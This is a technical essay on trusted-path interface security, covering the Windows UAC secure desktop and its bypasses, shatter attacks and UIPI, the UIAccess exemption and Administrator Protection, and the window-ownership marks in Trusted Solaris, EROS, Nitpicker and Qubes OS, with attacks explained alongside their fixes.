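To elevate a program is to run it with administrator rights. Microsoft's *The Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 Developer Story* (2006) describes the steps, which for an administrator who double-clicks a program are as follows:

1. Explorer asks Windows to start the program.
2. Windows checks whether the program needs administrator rights. Newer programs declare this in a manifest, a block of settings inside the program file. For older programs, Windows looks for signs of an installer, such as "setup" in the file name.
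3. If the program needs the rights, Windows does not start it and returns an error code meaning that elevation is required.
4. Explorer passes the request to the Application Information Service, which runs under SYSTEM, the most privileged Windows account.
5. The service checks the program's declared needs and the machine's policy again, then displays the prompt.
6. The user clicks Yes (Continue in Vista). The service fetches the full token and uses it to start the program on the user's ordinary desktop.

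Windows asks for approval even though the user has just double-clicked the program, because a request from Explorer is no evidence that a person made it. Explorer runs with the filtered token, like the user's other programs, so any of those programs can send it keystrokes.

The prompt identifies the program. In Vista, the prompt's colour also indicated the publisher: blue-green for a part of Windows, grey for a program with a trusted digital signature, yellow for one that was unsigned or not yet trusted, and red for one that was blocked. The colours did not indicate what the program would do with its new rights.

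Because programs can trigger the prompt, Microsoft limited when they can interrupt the user. *Windows Vista Application Development Requirements for User Account Control Compatibility* (Allen, 2007) gives the example of an installer that finishes downloading while the user is reading e-mail. Its request waits as a blinking button on the taskbar, and Windows does not switch to the secure desktop automatically. Vista also blocks programs that request elevation at logon. Allen presents these rules as conveniences, but the first also prevents a background program from controlling when the prompt appears.

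### What the secure desktop keeps out

The Windows operating system groups windows into desktops, desktops into window stations, and window stations into sessions. A session contains everything that runs for one logon. Each window station has its own clipboard and one or more desktops. Only one window station per session can show windows on the monitor and receive input, and it contains both the user's desktop and the secure desktop.

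According to Microsoft, only Windows processes can access the secure desktop. In practice, this means processes running as SYSTEM. A program with administrator rights could get around this by installing a service that runs as SYSTEM. But UAC is meant to restrain programs without administrator rights, and the secure desktop's access permissions keep those programs out.

When the prompt appears, users seem to see their own desktop, darkened, with the prompt on top. The darkened background is a still bitmap of the user's desktop that Windows draws on the secure desktop. The real windows are still running out of sight on the other desktop, so a playing video appears to freeze.

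An ordinary program can keep drawing on the user's desktop, but the monitor does not show the result until the user has answered, so an overlay cannot cover the prompt. The program cannot take a screenshot of the prompt either, because it can copy the image only of a desktop that it has permission to open. It also cannot send clicks or keystrokes to the secure desktop.

A prompt on the user's own desktop would be much less protected. User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI), another Vista feature, stops ordinary programs from sending most input to the windows of elevated ones, but Microsoft told developers that a less privileged program can still paint over a more privileged program's window. An overlay could therefore hide the name of the program requesting elevation.

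### Forged consent and forged password prompts

A program can still imitate the secure desktop by taking a screenshot of the user's desktop, darkening it, displaying it across the whole screen and drawing a false prompt in the middle. Microsoft acknowledges that malware can do this. The danger depends on whether the false prompt asks for a click or a password.

Administrators normally see a consent prompt, which they can only approve or refuse. If malware forges this prompt, the user's click goes to the malware instead of the Application Information Service, so Windows does not elevate any program.

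Standard users see a credential prompt, which asks for an administrator's password. Malware can forge this prompt to steal the password. Microsoft argues that the malware still does not gain administrator rights, because other protections hinder it from entering the stolen password in the genuine prompt. That argument is reasonable for that computer, since malware cannot type on the secure desktop.

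But the password may work on other computers. Allen explains that if a domain account is an administrator on another Vista computer, it receives the full token when it logs on there remotely, and UAC does not apply. A support technician who types such an account's password into a forged prompt may therefore give the attacker control of other machines. Vista does not let accounts that exist only on one computer elevate over a remote connection.

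A program can show a forged prompt without triggering UAC, because it does not need administrator rights to fill the screen. The forged password windows that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested were part of an ordinary web page and required no installation. Microsoft is therefore too optimistic when it says that a forged prompt can appear only if the user has already installed malware, which UAC makes harder to do silently.

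Requiring Ctrl+Alt+Del is therefore most useful before a user types credentials, and adds little to a consent prompt. Administrators can configure Windows to require the keys for UAC's credential dialog. Pressing them then leads to a password field on the secure desktop if the request is genuine. If the prompt is forged, no request is waiting, so Windows switches away from it and shows the usual menu of security options. In *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* (Microsoft, 2007), Mark Russinovich describes leaving this requirement off by default as trading security for usability. As at logon, the requirement protects only users who insist on pressing the keys before typing a password.

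The risk from a forged prompt also depends on the type of account. Microsoft recommends a standard account as more secure, but its user must enter an administrator's password at every elevation, and a forged prompt can capture it. An administrator whose real prompts require only a click on "Yes" can treat any UAC prompt that asks for a password as forged.

Malware can also request elevation through a genuine prompt instead of forging one. If the user approves by mistake, the secure desktop passes that approval to Windows unaltered.

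### Choices that weakened the design

Windows lets administrators turn off the policy "Switch to the secure desktop when prompting for elevation". Windows 7 also offered ordinary users a setting that kept the prompt but did not dim the screen. With either choice, the prompt appears on the user's own desktop, where other programs can capture an image of it or draw over it.

Windows 7 made a more serious change by removing many prompts. People had complained about how often Vista interrupted them, so Microsoft allowed selected programs of its own to elevate automatically. *Windows 7 UAC whitelist*, a critical account by an independent Windows developer, reports about 70 such programs. A larger group, including Calculator, Notepad and Paint, could use certain elevated Windows components without a prompt. For example, a user could create a folder inside the protected Program Files directory from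 Paint's "Open" dialog without being asked for approval.

This undid Vista's reason for showing a prompt after a double-click. Ordinary programs can control other programs that run at the same level, so malware could gain administrator rights through a Microsoft program that elevates silently. In February 2009 the critic wrote a program that used this weakness to run any command as administrator without a prompt. The highest UAC setting restored the prompts and blocked the attack, but it was not the default. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, notes that few people change the default. It also cites a public collection of 81 techniques for bypassing UAC. Microsoft has fixed some of them, but others still work silently on recent versions of Windows 11.

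The critic blamed the excessive prompts on the way Explorer and the Control Panel used UAC, and wanted Microsoft to rewrite those programs instead of changing UAC. Rewriting them would have helped standard users as well. Automatic elevation reduced prompts only for administrators, so it gave people another reason not to move to the standard accounts that Microsoft recommended.

Judged by the questions drawn from the Orange Book and the Common Criteria, the secure desktop does well at stopping other programs from covering, reading or clicking the prompt. Automatic elevation fails on a different question, whether the system refuses to perform the operation except through the prompt.

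### Why UAC was not a security boundary

Microsoft did not promise that UAC would stop every such route. Russinovich defines a security boundary as a wall that code and data cannot cross unless a security policy authorises it. Windows has such a boundary between two users' accounts in separate sessions, and any way across it counts as a security bug. He wrote that UAC elevation created no new boundary, so even an easy way around it was not a security bug.

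His main reason is that a program an administrator approves runs in the same account as the administrator's ordinary programs. They share files and settings, so an ordinary program can alter something that the elevated program will later load. The elevated program also runs on the user's desktop and in the user's session, where elevated and ordinary programs can exchange data through shared memory. An elevated program that fails to check this data may run an attacker's code. The trusted path doesn't prevent either attack, because it protects only the decision to elevate.

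Elevation with another administrator's password is stronger because the elevated program runs in a different account. According to Google Project Zero, the user's ordinary programs cannot change that account's files or use its token, and automatic elevation does not apply. But sharing the second account's password with everyday users would be a large risk, so the method mainly suits cases where a technician comes over and types it.

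Russinovich gave UAC a different purpose, which was to get everyone running as a standard user by default and developers writing their software accordingly. One reader of his article cited a Cakewalk product that no longer needed administrator rights because of UAC. Another objected that weak protection is worse than none because it creates a false sense of security. This objection has some force, because users cannot tell from the dimmed screen and the shield icon that Microsoft does not treat a UAC bypass as a bug.

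### Administrator Protection

In *Administrator protection on Windows 11*, Holdsworth (2024) announced Microsoft's replacement for the administrator's consent prompt as "a new security boundary" and promised that the company would fix reported security bugs. She described UAC, by contrast, as a defence-in-depth feature, meaning an extra layer that other protections do not rely on.

The user signs in with a token that lacks administrator rights. Every time a program needs those rights, Windows asks the user to authorise the operation, by default through Windows Hello, which accepts a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan. Windows then creates an administrator token from a hidden account generated for this purpose, which has its own profile of user files and settings. Windows gives the token to the requesting process and destroys it when the process ends.

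Like UAC, Administrator Protection gives administrator rights only to approved programs. Replying to a question on Holdsworth's announcement about how the two differ, a Microsoft employee said that Windows now discards the token after the task. The separate account is the more important difference, because it closes the routes through shared files and settings that Russinovich had described. Google Project Zero regards Administrator Protection as a third form of UAC because it uses much of the same code. It provides the separation of a second administrator account, but the hidden account has no password to share or steal.

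| | Consent prompt for administrators | Credential prompt for standard users | Administrator Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account that runs the elevated program | The user's own | Another administrator's | A hidden account |
| What the user provides | A click | An administrator's password | A Windows Hello check by default |
| Automatic elevation | For some Microsoft programs since Windows 7 | None | None |
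| What a forged prompt can collect | Nothing useful | An administrator's password | A PIN, or a password if the user types one |

Administrator Protection requires administrators who previously only clicked "Yes" to prove who they are, which makes forging the prompt somewhat more useful to an attacker. However, a stolen Windows Hello PIN is less useful than a stolen password because it works only on the device where the user set it up. Organisations can also choose a prompt that asks only for consent.

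The user can still approve the wrong request. In its analysis, Google Project Zero counted an attack as a bypass only if it gained administrator rights without showing a prompt. It also cautioned that the program name in the prompt does not necessarily indicate how those rights will be used.

### Release, withdrawal and return

In November 2024 Holdsworth wrote that Microsoft aimed to turn Administrator Protection on by default "very soon". According to Google Project Zero, Microsoft released it in an optional Windows 11 update in 2025, but had disabled it by 1 December because of an application compatibility problem. The separate profile can cause such problems because a program that saves its settings while elevated saves them in the hidden account's profile, and may not find them when it next runs normally.

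The feature returned on 27 August 2026. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) lists it as available with update KB5120998 for the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions of Windows 11, but off by default. It is not yet available on Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud-hosted desktops. Microsoft's *The August 2026 Windows non-security preview update is now available* (2026) says organisations can enable it through Group Policy or Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. The switch in the Windows Security app, which home users are most likely to find, is still marked as a preview.

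Microsoft appears to treat Administrator Protection as a security boundary, since it fixed all nine bypasses that Google Project Zero reported, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates another as high severity. But on a Windows 11 computer where nobody has turned the feature on, an administrator still has the older UAC, including automatic elevation at the default setting.

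## Stopping programs from driving each other's windows: shatter attacks and privilege isolation

The secure desktop protects the user's decision to give a program administrator rights. But after the user clicks Yes, the program opens its windows on the ordinary desktop, next to programs without those rights. If one of those other programs could type into an administrator's command prompt, it could wait until the user approved a legitimate program and then send that program its own commands, without having to forge or click the consent prompt.

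### Window messages

Windows generates a window message each time the user presses a key, moves the mouse or clicks a control such as a scroll bar, and delivers it to the application concerned (Microsoft, 2002). Programs can also send messages to each other's windows. For example, WM_KEYDOWN reports a key press, WM_GETTEXT requests a window's text and WM_SETTEXT replaces it.

A program that receives WM_KEYDOWN normally acts as if the user had pressed the key, whether the message came from the keyboard or from another program. Before Vista, Windows did not check whether the sender was allowed to control the receiver, so any program on a user's desktop could control any other program's window there, as Google Project Zero recounts. Ordinary programs could not reach the logon dialog, because it was on the separate Winlogon desktop.

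This did not help an attacker gain privileges as long as every program on the desktop had the same ones, but it became dangerous when a program with more privileges opened a window there.

### The shatter attack

In *White paper*, a post to the security mailing list Bugtraq, Paget (2002) announced the shatter attack, which Paget believed was the first public example of an attack exploiting this weakness. It let a person with an ordinary account take over a more privileged program by sending messages to its window.

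The attack relied on WM_TIMER, a message Windows sends to a program when a timer it set expires. The message can include the address of a callback function, which is code for the program to run. Windows did not check that the receiving program had set a timer, so an attacker's program could send WM_TIMER to a privileged program with any address, and the privileged program would run the code there.

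By default, several processes on the user's desktop ran as LocalSystem, the SYSTEM account that Windows services use. Anyone who could log on and run a program could therefore gain complete control of the computer. The attack did not work over the internet, so it mainly threatened workstations and terminal servers, machines that many people log on to remotely.

The privileged programs lacked a trusted path for input. Their developers may have intended only the user to operate the programs' windows, but any program on the desktop could send those windows instructions.

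### The dispute over the cause

Paget blamed these vulnerabilities on the design of the Windows programming interface, which dated from Windows NT 3.1 in 1993. Paget wrote that Microsoft could not fix them with a patch because they were inherent in how the interface worked. Paget compared shatter attacks to buffer overflows, a flaw that can occur in any company's software.

Others blamed the applications. Howie (2002) replied on Bugtraq that there was "no excuse" for putting a LocalSystem process's window on a user's desktop, and knew of no Microsoft application that did so. In *Information About Reported Architectural Flaw in Windows* (2002), published the following month, Microsoft accepted that the attack worked but attributed the flaw to the privileged services. All services on the user's desktop were peers by design, so each effectively had the privileges of the most powerful one. Microsoft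 had documented this issue since 1994. Contrary to Howie's impression, the company found a few of its own services running there with inappropriately high privileges.

In December 2002 Microsoft changed its position and said that a privileged program could safely share a desktop with ordinary ones if it checked every request before acting. Attackers could use the WM_TIMER message even against a program that did this, so Microsoft called the message "the real culprit". Microsoft's patch stopped WM_TIMER from running callbacks that the receiving program had not registered.

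Seven months later, Microsoft (2003) disclosed that a different message could be used the same way against Utility Manager, the Windows 2000 program for starting and stopping accessibility tools such as the Narrator screen reader. Utility Manager ran with LocalSystem privileges and did not properly check messages sent to its list of tools, so an attacker could make it run code at an address of the attacker's choice.

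Paget had reported that flaw too. *Click Next to Continue* (Paget, 2003) argued that fixing one vulnerability at a time left systems open, and named four standard window components, including the multi-line text box, that made any program using them easy to exploit. The claim that Microsoft could not fix the problem was wrong for WM_TIMER but largely right for shatter attacks as a whole. As long as any program could send any message to any window, a single missing check in a privileged program was enough for an attack.

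A program that checks requests can reject an invalid callback address, but a false key press may contain exactly the same data as a real one. Paget proposed a new version of the function that programs use to collect messages, which would also identify each message's source. Existing software would still have worked, but developers would have had to rewrite their programs to benefit, and Paget was unsure whether the Windows kernel tracked the source. The alternative was to change the architecture, which Paget expected to break a lot of software.

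### Moving services to their own session

In Vista, Microsoft changed the architecture so that the operating system enforced the separation Howie had expected developers to maintain. Services ran in their own session, Session 0, and users' programs no longer ran there. Any window a service still opened appeared on a desktop that ordinary programs could not reach.

But UAC put privileged windows back on the user's desktop. Microsoft could not move approved programs to another session without changing how people used Windows, so it had to protect their windows on the shared desktop.

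### Integrity levels

Ordinary access permissions alone could not protect an administrator's elevated programs from ordinary ones, because they grant access to users and groups, and under UAC both kinds of program run in the same account. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* explains that the company therefore added integrity levels, labels that represent how trusted a program is.

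The four main levels are low, medium, high and system. Most programs run at medium, including an administrator's programs unless they are elevated. Elevated programs run at high and services at system. A few programs that handle untrusted data, such as Vista's Internet Explorer in protected mode, run at low. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* gives each level a number, spaced 4,096 apart to leave room for intermediate levels.

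When a program tries to open a file, a process or another protected object, Windows compares the program's integrity level with the object's before it checks the ordinary permissions. By default, a program cannot modify an object with a higher level. For processes, Windows also blocks reading, because an elevated program's memory may contain passwords. According to Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, the integrity rules still let a lower-level program terminate a higher-level one.

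Integrity levels mainly prevent tampering and do less to prevent data theft. In *UAC*, a 2007 post on the Invisible Things blog, the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska pointed out that an attacker who took over the low-integrity browser could still read all the user's files. Microsoft allowed this deliberately, because strict limits on sharing information would have disrupted existing applications and everyday actions such as copy and paste. It warned developers not to treat integrity levels as a complete barrier between programs.

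### What UIPI blocks

User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) applies integrity levels to windows. When a program first uses the Windows graphics functions, Windows records the program's integrity level and applies it to all the program's windows until the program exits.

In general, a program cannot send messages that would change a higher-level program's window, though messages that only read from the window usually get through. The functions for sending messages return success even when Windows discards the message, so the sender cannot tell from the return value that UIPI blocked it.

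UIPI also restricts hooks, which are code that a program registers to monitor or intercept events such as keystrokes. Some hooks load the program's code into other processes, which would give an attacker much more power than sending messages. The following table combines the rules in Microsoft's design paper and its *New UAC Technologies for Windows Vista*.

| Action by a medium-level program | Result for a high-level program |
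|---|---|
| Send a message that changes a window, such as WM_SETTEXT | Blocked |
| Send a message that reads from a window, such as WM_GETTEXT | Generally allowed |
| Check whether a window's identifier is valid | Blocked |
| Attach a hook to the program or use one to record its input | Blocked |
| Load a code library into the program | Blocked |
| Paint over a window | Allowed |
| Share a clipboard with the program | Allowed |

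UIPI does not restrict messages from a higher level to a lower one, or between programs at the same level. A malicious medium-level program can therefore still operate a medium-level password manager. The only way Rutkowska found to protect her most sensitive programs from this was to run them at high level from an administrator account, which gave them far more power over the computer than they needed.

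UIPI protects the input half of the trusted path but not the output half, because a medium-level program can still use an overlay to mislead the user about what they are clicking. Similarly, because the clipboard is shared, another program can replace a command after the user copies it and before they paste it into an administrator's command prompt.

Early versions also did not fully enforce the rule. On Rutkowska's Vista computer, a low-integrity program could send WM_KEYDOWN messages to an administrator's command prompt and run any command. The attack worked only if the user had such a prompt open, but a malicious program could keep checking until one appeared.

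Programs also communicate in other ways besides window messages. In 2019, researchers found flaws in the Windows component that manages keyboard layouts and input methods (software for typing languages such as Chinese). According to the University of Michigan's *Keep Windows updated; IA monitoring unpatched Windows flaws*, these flaws could let any application read and write data in more privileged ones.

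### The exemption for accessibility programs

UIPI would have stopped some disabled people from using administrator programs. A screen reader reads the contents of other programs' windows aloud, and its user may also rely on it to press buttons in those windows. If the screen reader runs at medium level, it can't do this with a high-level window, because the few messages that UIPI lets through are not enough.

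Microsoft therefore created the UIAccess flag, which Windows can set in a program's access token. A program with this flag can send input to any window, monitor the keyboard while the user types into higher-level programs, and bring its own window to the front. A program cannot set the flag for itself, so the service that starts elevated programs under UAC does it. The service checks three conditions:

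1. The program's manifest must request UIAccess.
2. The program must have a digital signature that the computer trusts. The certificate does not have to be a special type for accessibility software, and Microsoft does not have to countersign it.
3. The program must be in a folder that only administrators can change, such as Program Files or most of the Windows folder. An administrator can switch off this requirement.

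If the program passes, the service starts it without a consent prompt, because users might need the accessibility program to answer the prompt.

The service also raises the program's integrity level. For a standard user, the level rises by 16, a small fraction of the gap between medium and high. This is enough to stop medium-level programs from injecting code into the accessibility program and using its UIAccess flag. For an administrator working with limited rights, the service raises the level to high.

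The exemption can also affect the consent prompt. Microsoft's *User Account Control* describes a policy that lets UIAccess programs turn off the secure desktop when a standard user needs to elevate a program. Turning it off exposes the prompt to overlays.

The three conditions establish where a program's file came from and that ordinary programs cannot replace it, but not that the program helps a disabled person or that a person started it. Any program the user runs can request that the service start an installed accessibility tool and can choose some of its startup options.

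### Five bypasses with a common cause

These weaknesses became important when Microsoft developed Administrator Protection, which replaces UAC's consent prompt and runs elevated programs in a hidden account. Microsoft invited James Forshaw of Google Project Zero to look for problems in preview versions, and the team found nine ways for a program to gain administrator rights without a prompt. In February 2026 the team reported that five of them stemmed from UIAccess and that Microsoft had fixed all nine, some before the feature's first release and the rest in later security updates.

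The five bypasses resulted from a mismatch between the old exemption and the new design. Although elevated programs had moved to the hidden account, accessibility programs continued to run in the user's own account, at high level and without a prompt. They were therefore exposed on two sides:

- An accessibility program shared files and settings with ordinary programs. Malware could change the settings that determined which code it loaded.
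- The accessibility program had the same integrity level as elevated programs on the desktop. Neither UIPI nor the integrity rules protected those programs from it, even though they ran in a different account.

Malware that injected code into an accessibility program could therefore take over an elevated program. Some of the flaws were in the three checks or in the service that performed them. For instance, the service treated one folder as protected even though ordinary users could install signed app packages there. It also checked the true location of a program's file but then started the program using the location the caller had supplied.

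Administrator Protection inherited several of these problems from UAC, where Microsoft had given UIAccess bypasses low priority and left them unfixed. Google Project Zero noted that Microsoft's design document did not cover UIAccess well enough, and argued that more rigorous testing would have caught many of the known bypasses.

Microsoft needed more than one attempt to fix at least one UIAccess flaw. Neowin's *Google exposes Windows 11 security flaw after Microsoft fails to patch it* reports that Forshaw told Microsoft about the flaw in August 2025. Microsoft released a patch in November, but Forshaw judged it incomplete and reopened the case.

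Microsoft eventually addressed the common cause as well as the individual flaws. With Administrator Protection on, accessibility programs run with a restricted version of the hidden account's token, so they no longer share files and settings with the user's ordinary programs. This is a much stronger remedy than another check on the program's file. However, malicious code that reaches high integrity level on the user's desktop can still take over an elevated program there.

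Whether Microsoft will fix future bypasses is less certain. Microsoft originally promised that Administrator Protection would be a new security boundary, but the feature's August 2026 release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), describe it as "not classified as a formal security boundary". This wording weakens the basis for Google Project Zero's earlier hope that Microsoft would treat any new way of running code in a UIAccess program as a vulnerability to fix.

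### Posing as assistive software

If a system keeps a channel open for assistive software, any program that can pass for assistive software can use it too. Windows can only check for properties that assistive programs are supposed to have, not for a program's purpose. Other programs can acquire those properties or take over a program that already has them.

Harmless programs do this too. According to Microsoft, some Windows credential dialogs have refused input from ordinary automation and remote-control tools since January 2026. In a SourceForge discussion (2026), the developer Andre Steden described a program that fills in user names and passwords in the Windows remote desktop dialog. It stopped working after the change and worked again once its manifest requested UIAccess.

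Without the exemption, some disabled people could not use administrator programs, so designers have to make the exemption harder to abuse. They can keep ordinary programs from influencing the assistive program, as Microsoft now does by moving it to the hidden account. They can also require approval when someone installs the program instead of each time it starts, so that users don't have to answer a prompt before their screen reader is running. Windows already requires an administrator to install any app package that declares a need for UIAccess.

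## Marking which program owns each window: Trusted Solaris, Nitpicker and Qubes

UIPI limits what programs can send to each other's windows, but it does not help users tell which program owns a window. The secure desktop avoids this problem for a few prompts by hiding every other window. The alternative is to leave all windows on the screen and have the display server always mark each one with its owner, in pixels that no application can draw. These marks can also protect ordinary programs that ask for passwords, such as password managers, which cannot use the secure desktop.

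The display server can draw these marks over whatever the applications have drawn. It must also deliver keystrokes only to the window with focus. Otherwise another program could read a user's password even if the user checked the mark on the password box and typed into the right window.

### Why the X Window System could not do this

X11, the version of the X Window System that Unix and Linux desktops used for decades, gives programs almost free access to each other. *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (Shapiro, Vanderburgh and colleagues, 2004) traces this to X11's designers, who wanted applications to work together as freely as possible. For instance, when a program requests the clipboard's contents, the X server cannot check that the user chose "Paste".

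Rutkowska's post on The Invisible Things (2011) describes an experiment that any Linux user of the time could repeat. The user runs the diagnostic program xinput in one terminal window, then opens a second and logs in there as the administrator. The first window displays a code for every key typed in the administrator's password. Running the two programs under different accounts doesn't prevent this, because both connect to the same X server.

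In *Wayland Compositors* (2014), the graphics developer Martin Peres wrote that any program running under X11 could read keystrokes, copy the whole screen, send forged input to other programs or block their input. A border naming each window's owner would have done little to protect users under these conditions. Other programs can also draw over the borders and title bars, because the window manager that draws them is just another program connected to the X server.

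Peres argued that most of these faults were impossible to fix because too many legitimate programs relied on the same features. *X11 myth* (2021) disputes this. It describes a change of a few lines to the X server that limited a keylogger to the keys typed into its own windows, while the window manager kept its access to all keys. Existing programs needed no changes. This is good evidence that X11 can restrict keylogging, but it does not cover screen copying or drawing over borders, and someone still has to decide which programs to exempt.

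### A reserved strip in Trusted Solaris

Some government users needed marked windows as early as the 1980s because they handled documents of several classification levels on one screen. MITRE wrote requirements for workstations for this use, called compartmented mode workstations, and the contractor TRW built a modified X server, Trusted X, to meet them. Shapiro and colleagues report that this work revealed flaws in X that nobody could fix without breaking compatibility.

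Sun's Trusted Solaris, which comes from the same tradition, reserves a strip at the bottom of the screen for the system. An icon called the trusted symbol appears there only while the user is interacting with the TCB, for example to change a password. According to Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide*, a missing symbol is a sign of a possible security breach. Oracle's *Solaris Trusted Extensions User's Guide* describes the same symbol in the successor system.

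A strip is relatively easy to protect because the display server only has to keep applications out of one fixed area. A forged password dialog can copy everything except the symbol. But the user has to look away from the dialog to the edge of the screen to notice that the symbol is missing, and it is easy to forget to look.

Trusted Solaris also labels windows, but with the sensitivity of the information rather than the program that drew the window. Two programs at the same level therefore carry the same label, even if one is malicious. Shapiro and colleagues criticise the compartmented workstation effort for paying almost no attention to hostile programs within a single level, such as a virus that imitates a password prompt.

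### A smaller display server: the EROS Window System

A fault anywhere in the display server may let an application forge a mark. Shapiro and colleagues therefore wrote a new display server in fewer than 4,500 lines of code, by their estimate about a tenth of the size of Trusted X. It runs on EROS, a research operating system in which a program can use a resource only if it holds a capability, an unforgeable token that grants a specific right.

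Most of the saving comes from moving the drawing into the applications. Each application draws its window as a bitmap in memory that it shares with the display server, then tells the server which rectangle has changed. The server copies that rectangle to the screen. The server also draws the borders and title bars, using a single built-in font, because an application that could choose the font could change how its title reads.

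Even so, Shapiro and colleagues concluded that an application can forge any label on a window's border. It can draw a complete false window, border included, inside its own window. Dimming every window except the one in use does not prevent this, because the application can also dim the area around its false window.

They therefore gave the window with focus a bright border and dimmed the others. The application can darken the contents of its own window, but it can't dim the real border, which stays bright around the forgery. The server also reserves a band at the bottom of the screen to identify the window in use. When a trusted program asks for a password, the server covers every other window with a transparent red layer and changes the band's appearance.

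EROS also reduces the number of prompts that need this treatment. Forging a "Save As" dialog gives a program no access to the user's files, because only the genuine dialog holds the capability to open them. The prompts that still need it are those for logins, passwords and cryptographic key passphrases, where the user's answer is itself valuable.

The EROS Window System remained a prototype. It could not yet run common applications, and a hostile program could exhaust the window system's memory by opening too many windows. The designers ran only one usability test, an informal one in which a four-year-old used a paint program, and they called it inconclusive.

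### Labels on request: Nitpicker

In *A Nitpicker's guide to a minimal-complexity secure GUI*, Feske and Helmuth (2005) reduced the display server further, to about 1,500 lines of code. Nitpicker handles only buffers (areas of memory holding an application's image) and views (rectangles of the screen that show part of a buffer). It does not draw window borders. Applications provide their own title bars and menus, so in normal use a window may carry no trusted mark.

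The user can reveal the owners at any time by pressing a reserved key, which switches on what Feske and Helmuth call X-ray mode. Nitpicker then dims everything except the views of the application with focus and draws a label on each view. It moves each label to a visible part of the view, so an application cannot hide its label by placing the labeled part of its window off the screen.

Nitpicker sends keyboard input only to the application with focus, and only the user can move the focus, by clicking on a view. A background program therefore cannot take the focus while the user is typing a password.

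X-ray mode keeps the screen free of permanent marks but, like Ctrl+Alt+Del, protects only users who remember to press the key. Nitpicker can also run a whole Linux system with its X11 programs next to protected applications. Its labels distinguish the Linux system from those applications but do not show which Linux programs can be trusted.

### How a window reaches the screen in Qubes OS

Qubes OS is a desktop operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines (VMs), which users typically divide by purpose, such as work, banking and untrusted browsing. A privileged domain called dom0 normally controls the real screen and keyboard. According to Qubes OS's *GUI virtualization*, a window's pixels travel as follows:

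1. A program draws its window through an X server inside its own VM. This server paints into memory and has no access to the real screen.
2. A process in the VM, the GUI agent, gives dom0 a list of references to the memory that holds the window's image.
3. A process in dom0, the GUI daemon, creates a matching window on the real X server and connects it to that memory. The software that runs the VMs accepts only references belonging to the right VM, so a malicious VM cannot use false references to display another VM's memory.
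4. When the program redraws part of the window, the agent reports the change and the daemon has the real X server repaint that part.
5. The window manager in dom0 draws a frame in the colour assigned to the VM and puts the VM's name in square brackets at the start of the title.

The daemon passes keystrokes and mouse events to a VM only while one of that VM's windows has focus, and no VM can send input to another. To copy text between VMs, the user presses Ctrl+Shift+C in one and Ctrl+Shift+V in the other. The daemon intercepts both combinations, so a VM cannot start the transfer itself.

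Programs in Qubes still use X11, but each VM has its own X server. When Rutkowska's readers repeated the xinput experiment there, they could record what they typed into other programs in the same VM, but nothing from dom0 or other VMs.

This arrangement makes the GUI daemon part of the TCB. In earlier versions, the daemon could read the memory of every VM, which Qubes OS (2020) called "a bit worrying" when describing plans to move it out of dom0. With the newer method in step 3, each VM shares only the memory that holds its windows. The daemon can then run in a separate, less privileged GUI domain, but the VM has to make an extra copy of each image.

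### What the border certifies

A green border means that the window belongs to the VM the user coloured green, and that whatever the user types there goes to that VM. The border does not identify the program. If an attacker takes over the web browser in a green banking VM, the attacker's fake password prompt has a genuine green border, as does a fraudulent website that the user opens there. Users who want the border to distinguish two programs have to run them in different VMs.

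Marks outside the border need the same protection. Qubes OS's security bulletin *QSB-104* (2024) describes a taskbar fault that let a VM change the colour of its icon. The taskbar's software required that no pixel's red, green or blue value exceed its opacity. A yellow pixel with a red value of 255 and an opacity of 254 broke this rule, so the red value wrapped round to zero and the pixel turned green. The fault did not affect window borders or title bars.

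The same bulletin describes an input fault. If a user pressed Enter to choose "Copy to other qube" in a VM's file manager, the focus moved to a prompt in dom0 before the VM had received the key release. When the user closed the prompt, the VM's keyboard auto-repeat generated more Enter presses, which could open the file in that VM when the user had meant only to copy it. This could happen even though the prompt was genuine and no program had forged a keystroke.

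### Full-screen windows and pop-up menus

A program that fills the screen leaves no room for a border. It could show a film, then pretend to leave full-screen mode by drawing a false desktop, with window borders of every colour. Qubes OS's *How to enter fullscreen mode* explains that the system therefore refuses VMs' requests to enter full-screen mode by default. Users can still make a window full-screen through dom0's menu or with Alt+F11.

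Users can also allow a VM to enter full-screen mode by itself. Qubes recommends that they then check whether the desktop is real by pressing a key combination that dom0 handles and the VM never receives. Alt+Tab, for example, switches between the real windows. Like Ctrl+Alt+Del, it works whatever the screen shows.

Pop-up menus and tooltips are harder to mark because they normally have no border. In X11, a program creates them with the override-redirect flag, which stops the window manager from managing them. The Qubes GUI daemon draws a two-pixel coloured frame inside these windows and limits each to 90% of the screen.

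Several faults have let windows of this kind escape their frames:

- In Qubes OS's *QSB #34* (2017), the daemon drew the frame only when the VM reported a change in the area beneath it. Some programs display a start-up picture with an irregular shape and never report changes outside that shape, so those windows had no frame.
- Qubes OS's *QSB #39* (2018) describes a case that the repair missed. If the VM sent no image at all, the whole window was white, including the frame. The bulletin blames the daemon alone, because a VM cannot be relied on to help draw its own border.
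- In Qubes OS's *QSB-073* (2021), a program could push some edges of the frame off the screen by setting the flag just before the window appeared. The 90% limit prevented it from hiding all four. The daemon now moves such a window back, but only after it has reached the forbidden position, and the project hopes to stop using the flag altogether.

### A false window inside a real one

Suppose a user keeps passwords in a green VM named "vault" and browses the web in a red VM named "untrusted". An attacker who controls the red VM opens a window and draws a fake green window inside it, with "[vault]" in the title and a request for the passphrase. The window manager in dom0 puts a red frame with the title "[untrusted]" around the attacker's window. The forgery fails if the user knows that only the outermost frame shows which VM owns the window.

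Qubes OS's *QSB-072* (2021) describes how an attacker could remove that outer frame. The attack exploited the division of work between the window manager, which frames ordinary windows, and the GUI daemon, which frames pop-ups:

1. The red VM opens its false prompt as a pop-up. The window manager ignores it, and the daemon draws a red frame.
2. Once the window is visible, the VM sends a message that changes it to an ordinary window. The daemon records the change and stops drawing the frame.
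3. The daemon does not pass the change on to the real X server, so the window manager continues to treat the window as a pop-up and does not frame it either.
4. The VM paints a green frame along the inside edge of the window, which now has no red one around it.
5. The user sees a green prompt and types the passphrase, which goes to the red VM.

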